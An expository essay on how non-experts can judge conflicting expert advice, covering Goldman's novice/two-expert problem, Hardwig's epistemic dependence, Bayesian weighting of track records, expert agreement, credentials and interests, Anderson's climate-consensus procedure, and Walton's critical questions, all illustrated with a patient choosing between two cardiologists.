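# How non-experts can judge advice they cannot check: testimony, questioning and debate

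## The problem of advice you cannot check

Most of what people believe about medicine, law, engineering and science comes from someone who knows more than they do. A layperson lacks the knowledge to assess a question directly, so they have to accept, reject or weigh the answer of an adviser, who may be a doctor, a lawyer or an AI system. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call an assertion testimony when someone else takes it as a reason to believe what was said. When two advisers contradict each other, the layperson faces what the philosopher Alvin Goldman named the novice/two-expert problem. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks whether a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other, and on what basis. Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) gives a recent example, in which some physicians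 urged people to get the bivalent booster, an updated Covid-19 vaccine, and others disagreed.

Suppose a woman notices that her heart skips beats, and two cardiologists look at the same tracing of her heartbeat. Dr. Hall tells her that the skipped beats are harmless and need no treatment. Dr. Weiss sees the start of a dangerous disorder and prescribes a daily tablet. Both doctors are confident. The tracing is direct evidence, meaning evidence about the question itself, but the patient cannot read it. To choose between the doctors, she has to use indirect evidence, which is evidence about how reliable each of them is.

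### Plato's false doctor

The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether one man can examine another's claim to know something, and so tell a real doctor from a pretender. He and his companion Critias are testing a definition of temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense, as a "science of science", meaning a knowledge of what is and is not knowledge, with no other subject matter. Socrates argues that a man knows health through medicine and building through the builder's art, so someone who had only the science of science could tell that a doctor knows something, but not what he knows. To test the doctor, he would have to find out whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in matters of health and disease. Critias agrees that nobody could do this without knowing medicine, so only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

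Socrates' conclusion about temperance follows if temperance is only a science of science. His premise about testing a doctor does not depend on that definition, and it still matters. It is open to doubt, though, because a patient who knows no medicine can often see whether she got better, even if she may be unable to judge what the doctor says. Goldman bases his most hopeful argument on cases of that kind. Socrates also says that if people could carry out such a test, they would hand each task to whoever understood it and live without error.

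### Hardwig and blind reliance

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with the nearly endless list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. In his formula for the layperson's position, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p, where A is the expert, B the layperson and p the claim. B has not carried out the inquiry that supports p and may never be able to. B also cannot judge the merits of A's evidence, and perhaps cannot even understand it.

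Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational. Any complex culture has more relevant evidence than one person could master, so if second-hand reasons did not count, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he considers absurd. Scientists rely on second-hand reasons too. Hardwig describes a particle-physics article with 99 authors, for which the equipment took about 50 person-years of work and the data perhaps another 50. Many contributors to such an article would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

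Hardwig also makes the more contentious claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p. When the patient discovers that Dr. Hall has good grounds for his diagnosis, the medical case for the diagnosis is no stronger than it was before. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* attacks this claim directly. Hardwig thought it mattered little, so long as one grants that B's reasons depend on A's.

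In a second paper, published in 1991, Hardwig called this sort of reliance blind, which can mean two things. In the milder sense, which Kappel (2014) reports in *Believing on Trust*, what a person knows may rest on reasons that only someone else has, as when a patient relies on a doctor. Kappel also finds a graver claim in the 1991 paper, that a researcher often cannot know whether a colleague in a very different specialty is truthful, competent and conscientious, and so has to trust the colleague without sufficient evidence even of these qualities. Goldman takes "blind" to imply that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert. That is hard to reconcile with the 1985 paper, where Hardwig says outright that the layperson's belief is rationally justified, but it seems fair as a worry about the graver claim.

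### A default right to believe others

The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley reply that a hearer can start by trusting a speaker without any evidence about her. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, introduces Burge's view with the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane. You have no particular reason to think her either trustworthy or a liar. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), you are entitled to believe her if you understand what she says and have no stronger reason against it. Burge thought that the force of this entitlement does not come from experience. Foley (1994) put less weight on that point but agreed that people may reasonably let others influence them without special information about their reliability. Graham associates this position with the philosopher Thomas Reid and contrasts it with the view of David Hume, who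 held that a hearer needs positive grounds to think the speaker sincere and competent.

The entitlement is a default that evidence can overturn. Goldman imagines a man resting in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The listener is entitled to believe the speaker until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

By default, the patient may believe either of her two cardiologists, Dr. Hall or Dr. Weiss, but she cannot believe both because she can see that their claims are incompatible. The default supports each doctor equally, so it gives her no reason to side with either. Goldman concludes that principles of this kind don't help here, and that she needs to learn something about the two doctors, or about what other people think, to decide between them.

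Hardwig was more pessimistic about cases where experts disagree. If the layperson has some way to rank them, he wrote, she can follow the best. Otherwise she must suspend belief or, if she cannot, form a belief on some non-rational basis. He thought she should not read up on her heart and make her own diagnosis.

### Goldman's version of the problem

Goldman also rules out self-diagnosis. He assumes that time, cost or ability will keep the layperson from becoming an expert before she has to decide, and that she does not trust her own opinions in the field enough to judge an expert by them. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with his own beliefs, but the patient is more like a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks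 whether a layperson can run comparable checks on an expert.

Goldman is concerned with cognitive experts, whose expertise lies in what they know, rather than with experts such as violinists or billiards players. He defines a cognitive expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, far more than most people have and above some minimum, and the skills to find true answers to new questions. Under this definition, someone with a great reputation but mostly false beliefs is not an expert. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, for a person who merely knows the existing evidence and which people hold which views. Hardwig had tied expertise to sustained and systematic inquiry rather than to true views, because often nobody can say whose view is true.

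In *Experts*, a later work with the same main title, Grundmann raises a different difficulty for truth-based definitions of expertise. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any question he asks. Max can acquire any number of true mathematical beliefs this way, but he is still not an expert. Grundmann seems right about what "expert" means. The point matters less to the patient, who would do well with an adviser who had connections like Max's, if she could find out that he had them.

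An expert's advice usually includes some claims a layperson can check and many she cannot. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the layperson cannot find out whether it is true, and exoteric if she may be able to find out, at the time or later. Some esoteric statements are so full of technical terms that they mean nothing to her. She understands others, such as "this heartbeat is dangerous", but still cannot check them. Whether a statement is esoteric also depends on who is asking and when. "The tablet will stop the skipped beats within a month" is esoteric for the patient today, but in a month she will be able to tell whether it was true.

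Because so many premises in the argument are esoteric, the patient cannot simply adopt Dr. Weiss's reasons for the diagnosis, the kind of reasons Goldman labels R. She lacks some or all of Weiss's premises, cannot easily judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections another specialist would raise. But she may have a different kind of reason, R*, for believing that Weiss has good reasons. For example, if she learns that Weiss has been right about this disorder for thirty years, she gains a reason of type R* but none of type R.

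Goldman complains that Hardwig gives this possibility short shrift. For a single expert the complaint looks overstated, because R* is then very nearly Hardwig's own formula. Goldman's addition is the comparison: a layperson might have R* for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than her rival's. He lists five places where such reasons might come from, without claiming that there are no others:

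- Each expert may argue for her own view and against her rival's, and the layperson can watch how well each of them answers the other.
- Other experts may side with one of the two.
- People who know the field may have assessed the two experts, and a degree or a licence records an assessment of this kind.
- One of the experts may have an interest or a bias that bears on the answer.
- One of them may have a better record of right answers to earlier questions.

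Goldman thought the last of these might be the best, and he called his conclusions a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". Levy is less hopeful, and argues that using the list as Goldman wants would take genuine expertise.

### How far a piece of evidence should move her

Even good evidence about an adviser is rarely conclusive, so the patient needs some idea of how much each piece should count. Goldman uses Bayes' rule for this, the standard rule of probability theory for revising a degree of belief. It is easiest to handle in terms of odds. If a claim has a probability of two thirds, the odds on it are 2 to 1. Write H for the claim that Dr. Hall is right and E for a new piece of evidence. Then

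$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

or, in words, new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Say the patient starts at odds of 1 to 1 that Hall is right. She sees a third cardiologist, Dr. Lind, who has not heard the other two opinions, and Lind also tells her that her heartbeat is harmless. Suppose a cardiologist like Lind says this to 80% of patients whose heartbeat is harmless and to 40% of those whose heartbeat is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The new odds are 2 to 1, so the probability that Hall is right is about 67%.

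The starting point matters as much as the evidence. If the patient had started at 1 to 4 against Hall, perhaps because the disorder runs in her family, Lind's opinion would have brought her to 1 to 2, so she would have moved towards Hall but still thought him probably wrong. A likelihood ratio of 1 would not have changed her odds, and a ratio below 1 would have moved her towards Weiss.

By this calculation, Lind's opinion is evidence about the patient's heart, despite what Hardwig says, because Lind is more likely to give it if the heartbeat is harmless. The weak point is that the two percentages are invented, and a real patient seldom knows such figures. She has to estimate them from what she knows about doctors, and her new odds can be no more reliable than her estimates.

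### Believing, favouring and acting

Writers on expert advice often fail to separate three questions the patient might have: whether she may believe Dr. Hall outright, whether she may favour him over Dr. Weiss, and what she should do. At odds of 2 to 1 in Hall's favour, the answers differ. A 67% probability that he is right is weak support for believing him outright and treating the matter as settled, since a person who settled every question that way would be wrong about a third of the time. Hardwig's advice to suspend belief is therefore reasonable when the question is outright belief. But 67% is enough to favour Hall over Weiss, and Goldman says explicitly that he is asking about greater credence as well as outright acceptance.

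What she should do also depends on the stakes. Even if she suspends belief, she still has to act, because going home without the tablets amounts to following Hall. Suppose the tablet's side effects would do her 1 unit of harm, and the untreated disorder would do 20 units, all of which the tablet would prevent. Then taking it makes sense whenever the chance that Weiss is right exceeds 1 in 20. That chance is 1 in 3, so she can reasonably take the tablet while thinking that Weiss is probably mistaken.

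## Checking record, agreement, credentials and interests

The patient with the skipped heartbeats can collect four kinds of outside evidence about Dr. Hall and Dr. Weiss: their past results, what other cardiologists think, their qualifications, and what they stand to gain from her decision. Past results are a sensible place to start because she can sometimes check them herself. A colleague's opinion or a medical degree helps her only if the colleague or the medical school is reliable. She can consider the doctors' interests last, since these mainly affect how much weight to give an opinion she has already heard.

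Guerrero (2017), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, separates four things a non-expert may want to know: whether someone is an expert at all, whether he is more expert than a rival, whether he believes what he says, and whether this particular piece of advice is likely to be true. A good answer to one question can leave the others open, since a brilliant cardiologist may be selling something and an honest one may be out of date. Guerrero thinks earlier writers, including Goldman, saw the problem of conflicting interests but may have understated it.

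### Track record

Laypeople can check some of an expert's past answers without having the knowledge that would make the expert unnecessary. Goldman points to esoteric statements that later become exoteric, like the forecast about the tablet. His own example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If the same astronomer keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, onlookers can infer that she has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they have no idea what it is.

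Repairs work the same way. An untrained person cannot say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but he can see that it runs again. Goldman also points out that many of these successes are too specific to be luck. A doctor has tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find one workable series of steps among indefinitely many possible ones.

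Goldman adds in passing that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones do, which matters a great deal in medicine. Suppose nine in ten patients with skipped beats lose them within a month whatever they take. A doctor whose tablets "work" for 90% of patients has then not shown that they help, and no single patient could discover this from her own recovery. Easy predictions mislead in a similar way, since a forecaster who predicts every evening that there will be no eclipse the next day is almost always right. The patient should look for specific predictions, made in advance, that a non-expert would probably have got wrong.

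She also needs the whole record. If Dr. Hall names ten patients whom he rightly reassured, she should ask how many he reassured altogether. Selection can mislead her even when every adviser is honest. If 64 people each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, two of them on average will get all five right, and those two are the most likely to advertise. Guerrero finds the public information about experts' records patchy and often shaped by their efforts to manage their own image. His example of a good record is that of a mechanic whom ten friends have used for years, always finding that her price was the best and that the fault never came back. I think this record is especially useful because the customers keep it, so the mechanic cannot edit it.

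 A layperson can build the same kind of record for an AI system by asking it questions whose answers she already knows.

Guerrero distinguishes this record of success from a record of integrity. An expert damages her integrity record by faking data, quoting people out of context, hiding results that went against her, claiming authority outside her field or selling her opinion to whoever would pay. He thinks a layperson usually needs both records, since an expert can have either skill or sincerity without the other.

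Grundmann thinks track records are useful only within tight limits. Scientists check many of their predictions in laboratories, where laypeople often cannot understand the results, and some fields make few predictions. His examples of such fields include history, mathematics and philosophy, which seem fair, but also biology, which seems inconsistent with his own example of an expert who forecasts the course of a pandemic.

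Goldman accepts that laypeople can seldom look up the record of the particular experts they are judging, but he thinks a few verified experts can support trust in many others. People with proven expertise probably pass much of it on to the students they train, and they can also vouch for colleagues.

### Agreement among experts

Agreement from several other cardiologists does not necessarily make Dr. Hall's view more credible. Goldman gives two cases in which agreement adds no support. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to accept his view than he gives alone. Similarly, a fourth person repeating a rumour adds no support if all four simply heard it and passed it on. Experts have a proven reliability that rumour-mongers lack, but reliability is not enough to make their agreement additional evidence. Followers who share all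 of the guru's beliefs are exactly as reliable as he is, and they still add no support for his view.

Goldman shows why with the likelihood ratio. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H, and write X(H) and Y(H) for their beliefs. The ratio for the two beliefs together is

$$\frac{P(X(H) \mid H)}{P(X(H) \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \text{ and } H)}{P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \text{ and not } H)}$$

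The first fraction is the weight of X's belief alone as evidence. The second is the weight Y's agreement adds, and it compares how often Y agrees with X when X is right with how often Y agrees when X is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the fraction is 1. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether or not X is right.

The table shows this for a question with two possible answers. X and Y are each right 80% of the time, and the layperson starts at even odds. X's opinion alone has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises her confidence in X's answer to 80%.

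| How Y forms an opinion | Y agrees if X is right | Y agrees if X is wrong | Ratio that Y adds | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Copies X half the time, otherwise judges independently | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

The middle row is probably closest to real life, because experts in a field share teachers, textbooks and journals. Partly dependent agreement still counts, but for less, and Goldman requires only partial independence. Grundmann mentions objections to the independence condition by David Coady (2006) and Jennifer Lackey (2013), which he treats as technical. Y's choice to follow X can also be evidence that X is reliable, if Y knows the field and compared several experts before choosing, even though Y has no separate opinion about H.

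Y's agreement with X deserves extra weight only if the layperson has some reason to think Y would have noticed a mistake by X. Y may have reached the conclusion without X, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, considered objections that X had missed, and found answers to them. This is why Dr. Lind's separate opinion was worth more than agreement from a colleague who had only read Hall's notes. Levy's objection about expertise applies here, because independence is hard to judge from outside a field.

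The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a non-expert could assume experts are independent until she learns otherwise, which would have let her judge a claim by how many experts agree with it. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other.

When experts disagree, the larger group can deserve less weight if its members repeat one another. Suppose five cardiologists call a heartbeat harmless, but four of them are only repeating the fifth, while two others, working separately, call it dangerous. If each is right 80% of the time, the five together contribute odds of 4 to 1 for "harmless" and the two contribute 16 to 1 for "dangerous". The combined odds are 4 to 1 that the heartbeat is dangerous. Goldman thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary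 scientists do, so he would not tell a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered the scientists.

Some dissent can make a majority more convincing, because it suggests that people in the field think for themselves. If twenty independent experts are each right 80% of the time, all twenty will be right only about 1% of the time. Unanimity might therefore suggest copying or an unusually easy question. The expected split is sixteen to four, which favours the majority by $4^{12}$, or about 17 million to 1. Twenty copies of a single opinion favour it by only 4 to 1. Real experts share too many sources of error for the 17 million figure to be believable, but a divided field of independent thinkers can still offer better evidence than a unanimous field of followers. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, similarly puts most weight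 on a consensus among scientists who differ in their fields, evidence and methods. Guerrero would also want their incentives to differ, since agreement cannot rule out a financial motive that all the experts share.

Grundmann points out that agreement among experts helps a layperson only if she already knows who the experts are. He suggests that she start by treating members of the scientific community as experts, because science, when it works well, admits trained people, tolerates unusual views and rewards criticism. She can then follow the view most scientists share, unless she learns that the system has broken down, as it did under Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine that displaced genetics. This sensible suggestion assumes she has reason to think that science chooses its members well. Much of that reason is probably that its medicines and aircraft work, which is the kind of track record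 Goldman describes.

### Credentials

Goldman also treats a degree or licence as a form of agreement. Examiners pass students who have mastered the methods they consider fundamental and know what they take to be the basic facts. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the field that awards it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's *House of Cards* (1994), a critique of the mental health professions, as evidence that a field can have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials also overlap with other forms of agreement. If Dr. Hall's old examiners now endorse his diagnosis, the patient should not count his degree and their endorsement as two separate points in his favour.

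Guerrero describes how credentials can mislead even in sound fields. People set up institutions that award sham qualifications, and rating services give an "excellent" to anyone who pays. Industries have created their own "peer-reviewed" journals to make friendly experts look respectable. Real qualifications can also mislead when someone uses a credential in one subject to claim authority in another that outsiders cannot tell apart from it. Credentials are also mostly a record of the past. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

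The patient should therefore ask whether a qualification fits the exact question. Grundmann illustrates this with a German dispute over nitrogen oxides, pollutants in diesel exhaust. The European Union's legal limit was 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and German cities were considering bans on diesel cars to meet it. In late 2018 the German Society for Pneumology, drawing on 400 scientific papers, argued that nitrogen oxides harm old and ill people even below the limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, published a reply with 113 co-signatories, most of them doctors. He argued that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers, who inhale far more, would die within months.

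In January 2019 Köhler met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Both men were professors, and viewers did not know whom to believe. Grundmann thinks a quick look at Wikipedia would have helped them. Wichmann was doing research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and most scientific experts shared his view. Köhler ran a hospital and had written a textbook on lung medicine, but had never done research on nitrogen oxides. His 113 co-signatories look less impressive for the same reason, since a doctor can treat lungs well without knowing how to measure a pollutant's effect on a population.

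### Financial and other interests

A patient can learn little from credentials about whether an expert is being honest with her. If she has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other basis for choosing, Goldman says she may trust the rival more. The biased expert need not be lying, because an interest can distort an honest opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

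She cannot tell from the two percentages alone how far to lower her trust, because they do not show how good the drugs were. Suppose that half the drugs deserve a favourable report, and that every report that is not unfavourable counts as favourable. Non-profit reports might then favour 90% of the good drugs and 34% of the bad ones, while company reports favour 99% and 91%. These invented figures reproduce the 38% and 5% shares of unfavourable reports. If she starts at even odds that a drug is good, a favourable non-profit report would raise her confidence to 73%, but a favourable company report would raise it only to 52%. An unfavourable company report would lower it to 10%, slightly below the 13% after an unfavourable non-profit report, because the company's experts had a motive to reach the opposite conclusion.

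The real discount could be smaller if companies mostly paid for studies of drugs they expected to do well, because part of the gap would then reflect better drugs rather than biased reports.

Guerrero describes an extreme case in which a person says something only because a sponsor is paying for it, and the sponsor would want it said whether or not it was true. A non-expert should then give the statement a likelihood ratio of 1, counting it as evidence neither for nor against the claim.

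Guerrero warns that people often learn nothing new when experts disclose their interests. Buyers already know that a car salesman wants to sell cars, and almost every expert has some interest in money, reputation or influence. Goldman worries more about interests that a whole field shares, because they can also bias the colleagues a layperson would ask for a second opinion. For example, researchers competing for funds may all overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

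Sometimes an adviser's incentives can be changed, instead of the advice being discounted because of them. A lawyer on a contingency fee gets paid only if the client wins. Guerrero also retells a story in which the China Southern Airlines officials responsible for protecting its computers from the year 2000 bug were flying on one of its planes when the year began. Such arrangements work only if laypeople can observe the outcome, and they can backfire, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price commit fraud to raise it.

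An interest may also affect an expert's recommendation more than her factual claims. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* argues that believing an expert and following her recommendation require different kinds of trust. The patient might believe everything Dr. Weiss says about the disorder but still doubt that Weiss has properly weighed the patient's dislike of side effects.

### Anderson's procedure for judging scientists

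Anderson combines these kinds of evidence into a procedure for citizens who have a secondary education and access to the web, but no scientific training. Her aim is to show that such people can judge whom to believe on questions that matter for public policy. Journalists have taken an interest in it too: the Reuters Institute (2026) gives her criteria a section in a paper written for them. The procedure has four steps:

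1. **Rank the speaker's expertise.** Anderson's scale has eight levels. It runs from laypeople, through people with a general science degree, scientists from other fields, and outside scientists with a relevant skill such as statistics, to scientists who trained in the field itself. Above them come scientists who publish regularly in its peer-reviewed journals, then those whose findings other experts build on, and finally the field's leaders. A speaker's weight rises steeply over the top three levels.
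2. **Look for signs of dishonesty.** These include conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics, and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.
3. **Look for signs of irresponsibility.** An irresponsible scientist avoids peer review, promotes theories that the public knows to be baseless, or chooses to associate with people who do. Anderson also counts a failure to answer refutations.
4. **Find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.** The evidence can be a review of the published research, a survey of experts, or a statement from a leading body such as a national academy of sciences.

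Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and then to accept it despite a few dissenters or a few cases of error and dishonesty.

The scale in step 1 measures standing within a field, which is a weakness if the field is unsound. Astrologers, for example, could cite one another, found journals and elect leaders. Anderson's references to doctorates, national academies and Nobel prizes exclude most such fields, but only because there is already some reason to trust those institutions.

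### The climate example

Anderson tested the procedure in April 2010 on the claim that human activity is warming the climate. She limited herself to what a person could find in the first few results of a simple Google search, or through prominent links from them. A search for "global warming" led to Wikipedia's article, which linked to others on scientific opinion and on the controversy.

She looked first for reviews of the research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concluded in 2007 that there was at least a 90% chance that humans had caused most of the recent warming. Naomi Oreskes's 2004 survey of papers found that 75% endorsed or assumed the view that humans were causing warming, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

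Surveys of scientists found similar results. In one, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause of it. Another study found 97–98% support among researchers with at least 20 climate articles. The doubters in that study had published about half as much as the convinced scientists. Anderson also found that 32 national science academies endorsed the theory of human-caused climate change.

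She then examined the other side's experts. The Oregon Petition, which rejected the consensus, had a reported 31,072 signatories in 2008, but only about 1,400 said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign. A US Senate list of more than 700 dissenting scientists included many people who were not scientists, and others who accepted the theory and had asked in vain to be removed. A think tank that promoted business interests funded one prominent sceptical website, whose contributors appeared to have no scientific training.

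A sceptic could object that journals might be suppressing good papers by dissenters. Anderson replies that the dissenters would then have published a substantial collection of unfairly rejected papers, together with the referees' comments, and nobody had done so. This is a good reply because it names something a layperson could look for. A reader who remembers Goldman's guru may also worry that the reviews, surveys and academy statements are not independent of one another. They do draw on many of the same scientists and papers, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. They establish that the consensus exists, but its weight depends on how independently the scientists reached it.

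Climate science was also a favourable case. Michael Fuerstein, commenting on a draft, pointed out that a similar search on supply-side economics produced confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson accepted this and blamed knowledgeable citizens for failing to provide accessible sources. Guerrero's complaint about patchy public records applies here too. The procedure seems to work best for large public controversies where others have already collected the evidence. It would be much less help to the patient judging two local cardiologists.

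Even on climate, many people did not reach the conclusion that Anderson found easy. In polls, the share of Americans who believed that most scientists thought warming was occurring fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. Anderson blames misleading media reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to judge experts by whether their claims suit one's values. In a study she cites, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed.

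The credentials were identical in both conditions, so people gave them more or less weight depending on the expert's conclusion. This is a problem for Anderson's procedure, because someone whose values have led her to a mistaken view has the most to gain from the procedure and is also the most likely to misapply it. She can reduce this risk a little by deciding how much weight to give an expert's record and qualifications before learning which side the expert is on.

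## Putting objections to an expert and reading the replies

Checks on record, agreement, credentials and interests may not help the patient decide which doctor to believe. Dr. Hall and Dr. Weiss may have equally good qualifications and nothing to gain from her choice, and she may be unable to look up either doctor's record. She can still put each doctor's objections to the other and see how they reply. This kind of exchange is the first source of evidence on Goldman's list.

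Laypeople often have no chance to put objections to an expert. Goldman points out that an expert may state only a conclusion, or may defend it at a conference or in a journal that the public doesn't read, so people hear about the reasons from a short press report. At the other extreme, a layperson may watch two experts argue at length. The patient is in between, because she sees the doctors separately but can ask each one whatever she likes.

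### Following the argument or watching the arguers

Goldman distinguishes two ways in which an expert's argument can give a layperson a reason to believe its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the layperson becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support the conclusion. Suppose Weiss tells the patient that the tablet will not interact with her other medicines, because she takes none. The patient knows the premise is true and can see that the conclusion follows, so she no longer has to take Weiss's word for it.

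In the dispute over the tracing, by contrast, Weiss says that one feature is a warning sign, and Hall says that the feature is common in healthy people. The patient cannot check either claim, so neither argument can directly justify her in believing its conclusion.

In indirect argumentative justification, the non-expert reasons from how the experts argue. If Hall argues in a way that suggests he has more expertise than Weiss, she can infer that his conclusion is probably the correct one. She has to hear some of his premises to do this, but she does not need to be justified in believing them.

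The patient should look for what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. Whenever Weiss offers evidence, Hall presents an apparent rebuttal, but Weiss never manages to rebut Hall's evidence. The patient can see that Hall has replied and Weiss has not, but she cannot tell whether Hall's rebuttals are true or whether Hall's unanswered evidence is any good. Goldman takes this pattern as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that Hall has more information about the question or a better method of using it. He distinguishes it from mere debating skill.

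Goldman puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies. If Hall answers at once, he may already know Weiss's points and have worked out his responses. But practised debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer this way, and a careful expert may pause because the question is hard. Goldman cites the legal philosopher Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it.

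### From performance to expertise, and from expertise to truth

The indirect route has two steps, and either of them can fail:

1. Hall did better in the exchange, so he probably has more expertise on this question.
2. Hall has more expertise on this question, so his answer is more likely to be right.

Goldman calls the first step an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what one has observed. Greater expertise would explain why Hall answered every objection. But he may have answered the same objections last week, or Weiss may have been short of time. The patient has to consider how likely these other explanations are before she concludes that Hall knows more.

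The second step can be weak even when the first is certain. Suppose Hall is right about 80% of such cases and Weiss about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. On a question with two possible answers, Hall will be right and Weiss wrong in 24% of cases, and the reverse in 14%. Hall is therefore right in about 63% of their disagreements, so a patient who knew for sure that Hall was the better cardiologist could still expect Weiss to be right in more than a third of them.

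Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, describes an argument by Mizrahi (2013) that experts do only slightly better than chance, so their word gives little or no support to a claim. Walton replies that an expert's opinion should count provisionally, for as long as it survives critical questions. This reply fits Goldman's approach, but it depends heavily on whether opinions that survive questioning are more likely to be right.

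Goldman's account has a gap here. He defines experts by their true beliefs, so greater expertise makes a correct answer more likely. But the patient observes only that Hall knows the evidence, the usual objections and the usual replies. That is expertise only in Goldman's weaker sense, and someone can have it while being largely wrong about the main questions in the field. An astrologer may have a ready reply to every standard objection to astrology. In cardiology the two kinds of expertise probably go together more often, because patients recover or fall ill whatever their doctors say, but the patient needs outside evidence to know that they do.

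### Finding objections to put

The patient's best source of objections to Hall is Weiss, who knows the field and has a reason to look for mistakes. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024), in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, suggest that experts should give testimony in the form "p, because q" instead of simply asserting p. If Hall says "harmless, because q" and Weiss says "dangerous, because r", the patient can ask Hall about r and Weiss about q. She can also ask each of them whether the other's reason might be true without changing the conclusion. The doctors do not have to meet, and she does not have to understand q or r fully to relay them, but she does need both doctors to give their reasons.

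She can also use a standard list, Walton's six critical questions, which he wrote for students learning to assess appeals to expert opinion. The second column applies them to Hall.

| Walton's question | What the patient might ask |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the expert as a source? | How many patients with a heartbeat like mine have you treated? |
| Field: is the claim within the expert's field? | Do you specialise in disorders of heart rhythm? |
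| Opinion: what exactly did the expert assert? | Do you mean that I need no treatment, or that it can wait? |
| Trustworthiness: is the expert personally reliable? | Would either choice benefit you? |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Dr. Weiss thinks it is dangerous. Where is the mistake? |
| Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence? | What in the tracing makes you think so? |

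The first, second and fourth questions mostly collect the kind of outside evidence she has already looked for. The opinion question prevents a common waste of effort, because two experts who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. Only the last two bring out the reasons she needs for an exchange between the doctors.

Walton's list omits the useful question of how much evidence an expert wants before raising an alarm. Avitabile and Demichelis retell an example from Irzik and Kurtulmus (2019), in which two teaching assistants each report a student for cheating. One accuses students only when he is nearly certain, while the other would rather accuse an innocent student than let a cheat escape. The teacher should treat their reports differently even though they sound the same. Similarly, Hall and Weiss might agree that the chance of a dangerous disorder is 10%, while only Weiss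 thinks that is enough to prescribe a tablet. They would then disagree only about which risk to run, and the patient knows her own wishes on that better than either doctor does.

Laypeople sometimes have factual objections too. Avitabile and Demichelis mention the Vajont dam in north-east Italy. Local people warned scientists that the valley's slopes were unstable, but the scientists disregarded them. In 1963 a landslide there killed almost 2,000 people.

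A layperson's objection will often challenge the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. John Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutter, and called an objection that the claim is false a rebutter. Walton takes the distinction from him. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red, but it stops being a good reason once you learn that a red light is shining on the object, even though the object may still be red. Similarly, the patient may remember that she was shivering when the nurse recorded her heartbeat. She can ask whether shivering could produce the feature that worries Weiss, even if she has no idea of the answer.

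### Telling an answer from an evasion

An answer to an objection gives a reason that bears on it. The expert can deny the objection and say why, or accept it and explain why the conclusion still stands. An expert who evades the objection usually repeats the claim, changes the subject or dismisses the person asking. A layperson can often tell an answer from an evasion without knowing whether the reason given is a good one.

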